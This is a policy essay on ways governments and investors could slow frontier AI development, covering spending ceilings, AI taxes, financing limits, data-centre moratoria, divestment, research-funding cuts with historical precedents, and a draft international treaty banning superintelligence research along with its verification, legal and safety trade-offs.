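A spending ceiling would also restrict companies that already own chips less than those that rent them. An owner can run its chips for little more than the cost of electricity and staff, so a limit on new spending would leave most of its research capacity intact. A start-up that rents the same chips would have to count the full rent toward its limit. Lawmakers could treat the two alike by counting the market rent of a company's own chips toward its limit, but the regulator would then have to know how many of those chips were used for research.

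A ceiling well below current spending would slow capabilities within months, because a company would have to cancel experiments and give up rented compute. A ceiling at current spending would do very little in its first year, because existing chips would stay in use and each dollar would buy more. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which could block SB 27 before anyone can test these predictions.

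### Taxes on AI use, compute and capital spending

American proposals to tax AI are driven mainly by the worry that AI will replace workers and so reduce revenue from taxes on wages. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* cites official estimates that federal revenue in 2026 will include $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes and $404 billion from corporate taxes. Bill Gates has called for taxes on robots and on AI tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, arguing that the current system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". According to Fortune (2026), the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said his firm would willingly pay a 10 per cent tax on its token use.

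By June, several progressive politicians, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, were suggesting taxes on tokens or on data centres' energy use, as Fulton (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. The table lists the more specific plans of 2026. Leddy surveys most of them in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, and Digital Today reported the investor Mark Cuban's plan.

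| Proposal | Date | What it would tax | Use of the money or other purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban's token tax | May | Commercial AI services, at less than 50 cents per million tokens | Federal revenue | Public suggestion |
| Senator Sanders, S. 4825 | June | Half the stock of the largest AI companies, once | A public wealth fund that could pay Americans directly | Bill |
| Senator Warner, S. 5054 | July | Ends immediate tax write-offs for AI data centres | Removes a tax break | Bill |
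| Senator Wyden | August | Ends several tax breaks and taxes the receipts of data-centre operators | Help for workers whom AI displaces | Staff white paper |
| Representative Casar, H.R. 10044 | August | AI sales or tokens | Public jobs programmes | Bill |
| Representative Salinas, H.R. 10102 | August | Data-centre electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Housing, public land, clean-up of waste sites | Bill |

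None of these plans is meant to slow the development of more capable models, but a government that wanted to use a tax for that purpose would probably start from one of their designs.

Greg Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on August 6, and it went to the committees on education and workforce and on ways and means. According to PRIA's summary, the bill would place an annual tax on companies that develop large models, sell access to them or modify them. Each company would pay 2 per cent of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3 per cent of what it earns from AI services, whichever is larger. Those rates would apply while unemployment, including people who have given up looking for work, is 5 per cent or less, and would increase as unemployment rises above that level.

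The tax would reduce research spending very little. If a company spends all its revenue on compute and pays the 3 per cent out of that budget, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, as Anthropic's is, the tax would delay its growth in compute by about eight days (ln(1 ÷ 0.97) ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.022 years). To keep the company's compute purchases level while its budget quadrupled each year, a government would need a tax of 300 per cent after one year and 1,500 per cent after two.

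The effect of the tax also depends on which tokens count. Rep. Greg Casar's office, in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), refers to the tokens that companies sell, while PRIA refers to those they process. If only sales count, a company that moves compute from its customers to its own research pays less tax, which is the opposite of what a slowdown policy requires. If internal use counts as well, the tax would also cover the tokens used by AI agents that do research inside the company. Even then, counting internal use would add nothing to the tax until the value of all the company's tokens exceeded one and a half times its AI sales, because below that point the 3 per cent charge on sales is larger.

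Cuban's version of the tax, 50 cents per million tokens, would raise prices by the largest percentage for the weakest models. It would add 5 per cent to the price of a model that costs $10 per million tokens and double the price of one that costs 50 cents. Cuban would exempt open-source models and anything that people run on their own devices, and a tax on commercial services would not apply to training.

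Taxes on infrastructure do apply to training, since it happens in the same buildings. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so its owner would pay about $88 million a year under Andrea Salinas's bill. That is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars such a site costs to build.

The proposals by Mark Warner and Ron Wyden could matter more, at least for a while. Companies can now deduct the whole cost of data-centre equipment from their taxable profits in the year they buy it. Under the ordinary five-year schedule for computers, they would deduct 20 per cent in the first year and the rest over the next five. A company that buys $10 billion of chips would then deduct $2 billion in the first year instead of $10 billion, and at the 21 per cent federal rate it would owe up to $1.68 billion more in tax that year. It would recover the money later,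 so the cost is the delay, worth about 2.6 per cent of the purchase price at an 8 per cent discount rate. A company whose purchases grow every year would keep owing more in extra tax than it recovered from earlier purchases. But a start-up with no taxable profit to deduct the cost from would lose nothing in the first year.

Leddy quotes experts who disagree about how much such taxes would do. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution thought that a specific tax on AI would slow its adoption but do far less than supporters hope. A company could also lose some customers to slower adoption without changing its research plans. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who wants to end subsidies for data centres, predicted that companies would build the centres anyway. If Lincicome is right, removing the tax breaks would save public money but barely change the pace of AI.

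Sanders's share tax differs from the other measures because a company that pays in shares keeps all its cash and can carry on with its research that year, while its existing shareholders bear the loss. Sanders called it a "one-time, 50-percent tax" on stock instead of profits, according to Thomson Reuters, and the findings in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describe AI as a public resource. The tax would slow research only if future investors feared a second one and demanded cheaper shares, or if the government used its stake to influence the company's plans.

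### Limits on loans, bonds and share sales

Financial regulators already restrict lending that they consider risky. They could use the same tools to make it harder for AI companies to raise money. The Bank of England has warned about the growth of AI borrowing, but its concern was financial stability, not the pace of AI research. A rule meant to slow AI would need a different legal purpose and, in most countries, would probably require a new law.

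A regulator might begin by limiting how much each bank can lend for AI. International standards generally stop a bank from lending any one client, or group of connected clients, more than a quarter of the bank's core capital (broadly, its shareholders' money). A bank with $200 billion of core capital could therefore lend $50 billion to each of several AI developers. If the regulator treated all AI borrowers as one client, the bank could lend them only $50 billion in total.

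Regulators could also make the loans more expensive by raising capital requirements. Banks must fund at least 8 per cent of an ordinary company loan with capital, so a $100 million loan needs $8 million. Quadrupling the requirement for loans to AI data centres would raise that to $32 million. If capital costs the bank 8 percentage points a year more than deposits do, the extra $24 million would cost it about $1.9 million a year, and it would have to raise the loan's interest rate by about 1.9 points to cover that. A developer that expects a new model to double its revenue would readily pay the extra interest.

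Besides borrowing from banks, large companies sell bonds, and many of the buyers are insurers and pension funds. Regulators could limit how much AI debt an insurer may hold, much as they already limit other concentrated risks. Private credit funds, which lend money from wealthy investors and institutions, face fewer such rules and might take over the lending. Suppliers can also finance a developer without lending it money. For example, a cloud company could accept shares as payment for compute, without involving a bank, bond market or stock exchange.

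Conditions on share sales would apply when a company first lists on a stock exchange or later issues new shares. A law could bar a frontier developer from doing either unless it agreed to conditions such as holding its research spending level or admitting embedded evaluators. American securities law mainly requires companies to disclose their risks and leaves investors to judge them, so Congress would have to give the regulator the power to impose such conditions. The law would come too late for the largest sale so far, which raised $81 billion for Anthropic. A ban on new shares would begin to constrain the company only as that money ran out.

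The effect of such a ban depends on where a company's money comes from. For example, two companies might each spend $30 billion a year on AI research. Company A pays for all of it from an established business that brings in $70 billion a year after other costs. Company B gets $10 billion from its customers and raises the other $20 billion by selling shares.

| Rule | Company A's research budget | Company B's research budget |
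|---|---|---|
| No restriction | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Ban on listings and new shares | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Spending ceiling of $15 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Both | $15 billion | $10 billion |

The share ban has little effect on Company A, which could double its research budget the next year and still have $10 billion to spare. Company B loses two thirds of its budget unless it can borrow or find private investors. Under the ceiling, Company A's wealth does not help it, because the law limits what a company spends, regardless of where the money came from.

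If Company A leads the field, the share ban removes its closest competitor and makes its lead more secure, but does not slow the frontier. That might ease the pressure to race, or it might leave one very rich company free to go as fast as it likes. If B leads, the ban would slow the frontier until A caught up. Limits on finance therefore work best while the most advanced developers depend on investors, and become weaker as those developers start to earn their own money. A government would have to use them early, when the case for restricting the industry is hardest to make.

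### Data-centre moratoria

Stopping construction restricts how companies can spend their money, whether they earned it, borrowed it or raised it from shareholders. It is also the only one of the five instruments that an American state has used on a large scale.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the US Senate on March 25, as S. 4214. It covers any site that its owner uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or racks built for at least 20 kilowatts each, both features of buildings for AI chips. The 20-megawatt threshold is low compared with the largest data centre of 2010, which could draw 100 megawatts, and some now draw 2,000, according to Resilience. Connected sites under common ownership count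 as one, so a builder could not avoid the moratorium by dividing a campus into small plots.

Under the bill, construction may not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to abandon half-finished sites, including data centres due to open in the next few months. A ban on new projects alone would work much more slowly, because new compute would continue to arrive for about two more years.

The ban also applies to upgrades, which the bill does not define. The bill's definition of a data centre includes equipment and server racks, so replacing old chips with new ones may well count as an upgrade. If it does, American computing capacity would almost stop growing. If not, operators could install better chips in existing data centres each year, and the moratorium would limit floor space and electricity more than compute.

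Companies could still decide how to use the chips they have. A developer that gives 30 per cent of its compute to research and 70 per cent to customers could double its research compute by moving 43 per cent of the customers' share to research. It would lose revenue, but it might accept the loss if it believed its rivals were stuck. A moratorium would slow the growth of the industry's research compute, but a determined company could still speed up its research for a year or two.

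The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws requiring the government to approve AI products before their release, prevent job losses due to AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. The laws would also have to ensure that new data centres did not raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment, that they created union jobs, and that local communities could reject them. One of the laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. These conditions do not directly cover the danger that most worries advocates of pacing, because a company could train a powerful model and use it to build the next one without releasing a product that needed approval.

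The bill's findings do draw on safety arguments. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity, and statements from 2026 in which Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei supported slowing down if others did the same. Sanders in effect used the executives' own warnings to justify a law that would bind them. The bill sets no fines, but the energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The secretary would also publish quarterly reports covering "all financial vehicles" behind each data centre's operation. A government that later wanted to limit AI lending could use these reports to identify the lenders. The bill also restricts exports of AI hardware to countries without similar laws, to guard against relocation.

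S. 4214 went to the Senate commerce committee. The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, carried by PBS, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a companion bill on June 24 (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Ocasio-Cortez's office, 2026). A new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and any federal bill not passed by then, including the tax bills above, lapses unless reintroduced.

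States have gone further, for different reasons. On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide moratorium on data centres. It halts new ones that need more than 50 megawatts, for up to a year, while officials write rules. Hochul cited the threat to utility bills and natural resources, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New York to impose country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). CBS News's *New York enacts nation's first statewide temporary ban on new data centers* likewise describes the purpose as protecting residents and the environment. The headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted development at $10 billion, which is about what Anthropic alone spends on compute in three months.

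Legislators in fourteen states had introduced bills to restrict data centres by July, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. Towns and counties have imposed most of the restrictions in force.

Local bans on data centres are a poor way to slow AI because a training run can happen almost anywhere with enough electricity. A developer that cannot build in New York will look at Texas or Ohio. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that federal rules could stop builders from moving to towns, counties or states with weaker ones. Bans in many places at once would still cause delay, since companies would compete for the remaining sites and grid connections. But a state that wants lower electricity bills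 achieves its aim when the data centre goes elsewhere, even if AI development does not slow down.

### Divestment by pension funds and other investors

Divestment needs no new law. The trustees of a pension fund or university endowment can sell its shares in frontier developers, and perhaps in the companies that build data centres for them, and buy no more. The fund can set its own conditions for reinvesting, such as an independent audit or a limit on research spending.

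When a fund sells its shares in an AI company, the buyer pays the fund and the company loses no money. Divestment can affect the company's research only by lowering the price of shares it sells later. If so many investors refused to hold Anthropic's shares that the price fell by 5 per cent, a share issue that would have raised $81 billion would raise about $77 billion. The company could make up the difference by issuing slightly more shares. The lower price would also give investors who do not have the fund's concerns a reason to buy, which would push the price back up.

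Competition weakens a lone fund's decision to sell, just as it weakens a lone company's promise to slow down, because the fund gives up any future gains while somebody else supplies the capital. Trustees generally have a legal duty to protect their members' pensions, and many funds hold the largest technology companies automatically because they track a market index. A fund could defend divestment more easily by arguing that AI shares are overpriced than by arguing that AI is dangerous, but then it would have reason to buy the shares back once they were cheap.

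A fund that sells its shares also loses its votes. If it keeps them, it can support shareholder resolutions that ask for limits on research spending or for outside evaluators, although founders with special voting shares can defeat these at some companies. Refusing to buy new bonds avoids part of this problem, since bondholders normally have no vote. It also affects the company more directly, because the buyer of a new bond gives cash to the borrower. A company that relies on debt must borrow again as old loans fall due, and a large group of funds could raise its borrowing costs each time. This would not affect Company A in the earlier example, which has no need to borrow.

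## Cutting research funds and banning research

Governments also pay for research, mostly through grants to universities. A government that wanted to slow AI development could withdraw its grants, leaving academics to find another funder or change subject. It could keep funding the research but attach conditions, such as a ban on certain experiments. Or it could make some research illegal, whoever pays for it.

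Grant conditions can also cover research that the grant doesn't fund. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) applies its safety rules for recombinant DNA to all such research at any institution that takes NIH money for it, including projects that private donors fund. Universities comply because they depend on the grants. Frontier AI developers receive few grants, so the threat of losing them would probably have less effect, though some developers may have government contracts that could carry similar conditions.

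### The AI cuts of the 1970s

In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed British AI research for the Science Research Council, the main funder of science in British universities. He claimed no previous acquaintance with the field, as the American AI pioneer John McCarthy pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. In his report, which the council published in 1973, Lighthill expressed "doubts about whether the whole concept of AI as an integrated field" was valid, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh AI group, defended its work and asked for more money for computers. His colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill.

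Alan Bundy, who joined Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, blames the report for a drastic reduction in AI funding in Britain and around the world in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). *Lighthill 1973 Report*, an introduction to an online copy, describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, although research continued. A new label, such as Longuet-Higgins's term "cognitive science" for using computers to understand the mind, lets researchers continue similar work after a funder has turned against the old label. Large-scale public funding returned with the Alvey Programme, which grew partly out of a research council meeting in September 1982. By then Japan had announced an ambitious computing project, and Britain did not want to fall behind.

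American AI laboratories depended heavily on the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA). In 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from funding research that had no direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Congress softened the rule a year later, but the agency kept shifting from open-ended projects to practical ones. Its five-year programme on speech understanding ended in 1976, and it did not fund the follow-up that researchers wanted. IBM kept funding its own speech group, which developed the statistical methods that later became standard. The Pentagon expanded its support for AI again in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade.

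In both countries the work shrank, some of it found other support, and governments restored funding when they began to worry about foreign competition. It is harder to tell how much the cuts themselves slowed AI. The historian Jon Agar writes only that people have considered Lighthill's criticisms a major cause of the slowdown (*What is science for?*, 2020). Early AI had also disappointed many of its supporters, and fields that don't produce results tend to lose money and people.

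### Embryonic stem cells, 2001 to 2009

The best measurement of a funding limit's effects comes from biology. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing and can share. Officials counted more than 60 eligible lines, but only about 21 became available to researchers. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money if they kept that work separate from anything federally funded. Some universities bought duplicate equipment to be safe.

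Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated the policy's effect in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). They counted the later papers that cited the field's founding articles, separating American papers from foreign ones. Comparing American output before and after 2001 would not have been enough, because the field was new and growing everywhere. They did the same count for RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that biologists had discovered at about the same time and that the policy did not cover. If American scientists fell behind foreign ones in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was the likely reason.

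American stem-cell research fell 35 to 40 per cent short of the level this comparison predicted. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the gap then narrowed. Researchers at elite American universities and those with partners abroad led the recovery. The estimate depends on the assumption that the two fields would have followed similar paths without the policy, and it is based on counts of papers, which measure progress imperfectly. Besides lost grants, the shortage of usable cell lines and confusion about the rules may have contributed to the early drop.

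In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem-cell research, and in March 2009 President Barack Obama lifted the federal restriction. The limit had worked for about two years, mainly on scientists who had no other source of funding. This is a discouraging precedent for slowing AI in the same way, because the researchers at the frontier of AI have the most money from other sources.

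### The gain-of-function pause, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and in virology it can make a virus more dangerous. On October 17, 2014, the US government stopped new funding for projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through the air. It asked scientists with existing grants for such work to pause voluntarily. Tests of naturally occurring viruses remained eligible for funding unless they were likely to strengthen the viruses, and an agency head could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

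The pause affected 21 NIH projects. Over the next three years the agency exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. As Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) noted in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), the pause was not a ban on the research, though people often remember it as one. A privately funded laboratory could legally have continued, although scientists also developed norms against the riskiest work.

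NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. A new framework required the health department to review proposals before funding them if they were likely to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. By 2019 the department had approved work by two of the best-known influenza groups, in Wisconsin and the Netherlands. The government announced a broader policy in 2024, but in May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials replaced that policy. The order also required officials to devise a strategy for overseeing research without federal funding, which the previous decade's grant conditions had not covered.

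The funding pause held back some experiments for years because few companies want to pay for making influenza more transmissible. A funding limit is effective when almost all the money comes from the government.

### Public grants and company budgets

The US government is a minor source of funding for AI. Its civilian agencies budgeted about $1.8 billion for AI research and development in fiscal 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The table compares this and two other public sums with Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, which was roughly $109 million a day.

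| Public money | Amount | Time in which Anthropic spends as much on compute |
|---|---|---|
| One National AI Research Institute, for five years | About $20 million | Under 5 hours |
| All US civilian AI research, fiscal 2023 | About $1.8 billion | 17 days |
| The National Science Foundation's whole annual budget, for every science | About $9 billion | 12 weeks |

Even if civilian AI funding has tripled since 2023, one company would spend as much as the yearly total in less than two months. Cancelling all the civilian funding would therefore barely reduce the money spent on frontier models.

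Grants matter more than their size suggests, because many good ideas are cheap to develop. Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, studied the innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), about half needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. At 2025 prices those chips cost about $250,000, which a university department can afford. Public money also pays to train many of the people companies later hire. But a doctorate takes around five years, so cutting the supply of graduates would do little about dangers that Amodei expects within 6 to 12 months.

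Withdrawing grants could make things worse, because it would weaken outside scrutiny of AI developers while leaving their own research untouched. Academics study how models fail and can publish findings that embarrass a developer. A government could avoid some of this harm by moving its money from capabilities research to safety research, but the companies' research programmes would continue unchanged.

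### A draft ban on research

A ban on research would bind companies as well as universities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, as part of a treaty led by the United States and China. They want to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades. By superintelligence they mean AI so much more capable than people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No government has adopted the plan, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

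The treaty would limit the size of training runs, but its designers think those limits would fail if research continued. Like a fixed dollar cap, they would become less effective as methods improved, and inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters of chips, and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Somebody might also find an entirely different approach that hardly needs specialised chips. Tightening the limits on compute is a poor substitute for a research ban. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that only very tight caps would dramatically slow the discovery of better methods, and suggested combining them with legal measures.

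The full text of the draft agreement (2025) divides research roughly as follows.

| Research | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop | Restricted |
| Training across scattered sites, or methods designed to get around the compute limits | Restricted |
| Better AI chips and better ways to manufacture them | Restricted |
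| Other routes to AI, such as imitating the brain | Restricted if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence |
| Medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models, robots for particular tasks | Allowed, unless the work advances general abilities |

An earlier version of the treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was broader and restricted any improvement to the capabilities or efficiency of frontier models, as well as all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The newer text covers only work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or undermine the treaty's inspections. But the commentary printed with it calls for prohibiting all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, which is close to the old rule. A researcher with a modest improvement to a training algorithm could not be sure which reading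 would apply.

An international technical body would settle such cases. Its research division, with a representative from each member country, would sort restricted work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited research. The body's director-general could change the boundaries immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto. Speed is useful in a fast-moving field, but a project could become illegal overnight without a vote in any legislature.

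Member governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, and they would have to stop everyone in their territory from doing it. The commentary suggests that they start by restricting publication and funding in their own countries, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Limiting research funding could therefore be an early step towards a ban instead of an alternative to one.

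### Checking that researchers comply

Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and receive reports from people who accidentally made a forbidden discovery. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside the riskiest organisations. This might be feasible because the field is small. The draft puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred people critical to frontier development. It also cites a gentler precedent, an international centre founded in 1994 that helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

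A country that suspected a secret site could request an inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council would decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Both could still use their intelligence services and encourage whistleblowers, and the treaty would offer those whistleblowers asylum.

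Scher's paper lists 28 ways to check a research ban and rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as probably the most effective against secret projects. One model is the US securities regulator's reward scheme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For companies that declare their work, Scher favours automated review of their code and monitoring of what their AI models are doing.

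The treaty's largest gap is small experiments, because it would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Eight were enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied. Inspectors would have a better chance of catching violations when somebody tried to use the results. Many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so developers need large experiments to find the good ones. Under the treaty, larger training runs could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would read the code before a run began. A secret discovery would be worth much less if nobody could openly train a large model with it.

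Governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into their classified programmes. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that this is a problem even when a government has no such programme, because other countries cannot confirm that.

### Whether illegality would deter researchers

A ban might work reasonably well even if people could evade it. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, the blogger TsviBT (2024) asked how a government could prohibit research aimed at AI more capable in general than humanity. TsviBT argued that illegality would slow the work because researchers "generally want to think publishable thoughts" and to do something their society considers good or at least neutral. Even the possibility of an FBI investigation might deter them. A secret project would also have trouble recruiting because it could not advertise and its staff could not put their achievements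 on a CV. Investors would have reason to stay away too, because a company could not sell the results openly.

Scher guesses that criminalisation would reduce total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, and calls the figure speculative. The effect on progress depends on how much each additional researcher contributes. Suppose better methods now cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If progress is proportional to effort, a tenth of the effort would reduce the yearly efficiency gain to about 12 per cent, and a hundredth to about 1 per cent. If progress varies with the square root of effort, because researchers often duplicate each other's work, the gains would be about 40 and 12 per cent. Even the smallest of these four slowdowns would be far larger than any that the taxes before Congress would cause.

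History gives the deterrence argument some support. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA research that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. British AI research shrank after the Lighthill report without anyone facing prosecution. Academics also care about their reputations and can usually find another interesting problem to work on.

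State programmes are harder to deter, because a government can give its scientists money, secrecy and a patriotic reason to continue. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s, then violated it by running an enormous secret programme. Deterrence would also leave the research to the people who care least about the law, who may be careless about safety too.

AI systems that can do research weaken the argument further, because the threat of prison or a ruined career does not deter them. Scher notes that a covert project now needs both compute and scarce experts, but will need only compute once AI can do the research. The draft agreement assumed in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much. METR's October assessment of Anthropic suggests that this assumption is out of date. A ban would now have to control what existing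 models work on as well as what people do, though monitoring models raises fewer civil-liberties objections than monitoring people.

### Academic freedom, speech and safety research

The proposed checks would seriously intrude on university life. Scientists who had broken no law might have to explain their work to foreign officials and report each change of job. Scher and his co-authors also list sting operations and lie detectors, although they concede that polygraphs are unreliable. They warn that bad actors could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. But they argue that a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That is a reason to accept some danger from the treaty if the race is the only alternative, but the surveillance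 would still be just as open to abuse.

The US government may generally choose which research to subsidise, so withdrawing grants raises few constitutional problems. Attaching conditions to grants is legally riskier. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not use a grant to make organisations adopt its views as their own. A ban on publishing would be the hardest to defend. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably protects commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. If officials classified research to stop its publication, courts would treat this as a prior restraint, a government order that blocks speech in advance. Courts presume such orders unconstitutional, so to block a paper on training algorithms, for example, the government would have to show that it posed a direct, immediate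 and irreparable threat to public safety.

The precedents are inconclusive. Since 1946 American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The government defended this rule in 1979, when it tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before a higher court could decide. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program, and a federal court agreed that the program's code was protected speech. An appeals court later distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine, but its opinion was withdrawn. Few appeals courts have considered the question, according to *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* in Scientific American.

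A law against running certain experiments might survive a court challenge more easily than one against describing them, because it would regulate conduct. Courts also allow more regulation of speech when a law applies regardless of what is said, as a noise limit for concerts does. A ban that depended on what an experiment might discover would be harder to present as neutral. The treaty's rules against teaching and publishing seem the most likely to fail in an American court.

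A ban on AI research would also set back safety research. Some researchers hope that AI will soon do much of the work of alignment. If so, a short pause might be enough, and a long ban would remove the best means of doing that work. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem, more capable ones would be more dangerous to build, and either might be misaligned. These are good reasons not to count on automated alignment, but even if they are right, the ban would leave human researchers trying to make safe a kind of system they were forbidden to build, with only older and weaker models to study.

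The draft reduces this drawback by keeping existing models in use and allowing exceptions for safety evaluations. Researchers could still study the failures of current models. They would have more trouble testing a new training method meant to make a model honest or obedient, since the same method might also make it more capable.

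## Defining what would be restricted

Any law that limits AI investment must define which payments it covers. The draft treaty on superintelligence classifies research by where it might lead, and a spending law would have to classify payments in a similar way. This is difficult because one payment can serve several purposes. A developer may use the same chips to train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next.

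### A company that spends $10 billion

A hypothetical company spends $10 billion a year on AI, with $4 billion going to serving customers, $3 billion to training and experiments, $1 billion to capabilities researchers, $1 billion to safety research and $1 billion to buildings. The table shows how much of this a law would regulate under three definitions. The last column shows the totals after the company relabels $1 billion of its experiments as safety work.

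| What the law counts | Items included | Regulated amount | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI investment | Everything | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| All AI research | Training and experiments, capabilities researchers, safety research | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Capabilities research | Training and experiments, capabilities researchers | $4 billion | $3 billion |

If the law froze a company's spending on capabilities research at $4 billion, the company could relabel $1 billion of its existing experiments as other work and spend another $1 billion on new ones. Its real spending on capabilities would rise to $5 billion, while its reported spending stayed at $4 billion.

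Under a limit on all research, relabelling research would gain the company nothing. But safety and capabilities research would share the same $5 billion, and a company in a race might cut its safety staff to pay for experiments. A limit on all AI investment leaves even less room for relabelling, but it restrains research the least, because the company could move all of the $4 billion it spends on serving customers to research. That would raise its research spending from $5 billion to $9 billion without exceeding the limit.

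### The American rule on investment in China

The US government has already drawn several of these lines for American investment abroad. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), which took effect on January 2, 2025 as 31 CFR Part 850, restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on chips, quantum technology or AI. Its purpose is to keep American capital from strengthening China's military, intelligence and surveillance services, not to slow AI in general. It is still the best example so far of how to write a legal limit on AI investment.

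The rule applies when an American buys shares in such a company, or debt that can be converted into shares. It also covers joint ventures, new operations in China and some stakes in foreign investment funds. A loan counts only if it gives the lender something an owner would normally have, such as a share of the profits or the right to appoint directors. The rule bans some of these transactions and requires the investor to notify the Treasury of the others within 30 days of completing the deal.

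For AI, the treatment depends on what the Chinese company's system is for and how much compute went into training it. Meeting the criterion in either column is enough.

| Treatment of the investment | Purpose of the AI system | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Solely designed for, or intended for, military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | More than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences |
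| Notification | Designed for those uses among others, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) or controlling robots | More than 10²³ operations |
| Neither | Any other purpose | 10²³ operations or fewer |

A deal that normally needs only a notification becomes illegal if the Chinese company is on certain American blacklists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List.

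The Treasury needed these criteria because the size of an investment is a poor guide to what it pays for. Ten million dollars could fund a shopping app or a system that picks targets for missiles. The Treasury therefore had to borrow a count of arithmetic operations from the regulation of AI models. That count is also a rough measure of cost. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²³ operations would take it about 69,000 hours and cost about $140,000. Reaching 10²⁵ would cost about $14 million. The rule requires the Treasury to review the compute criteria periodically but sets no schedule for changing them.

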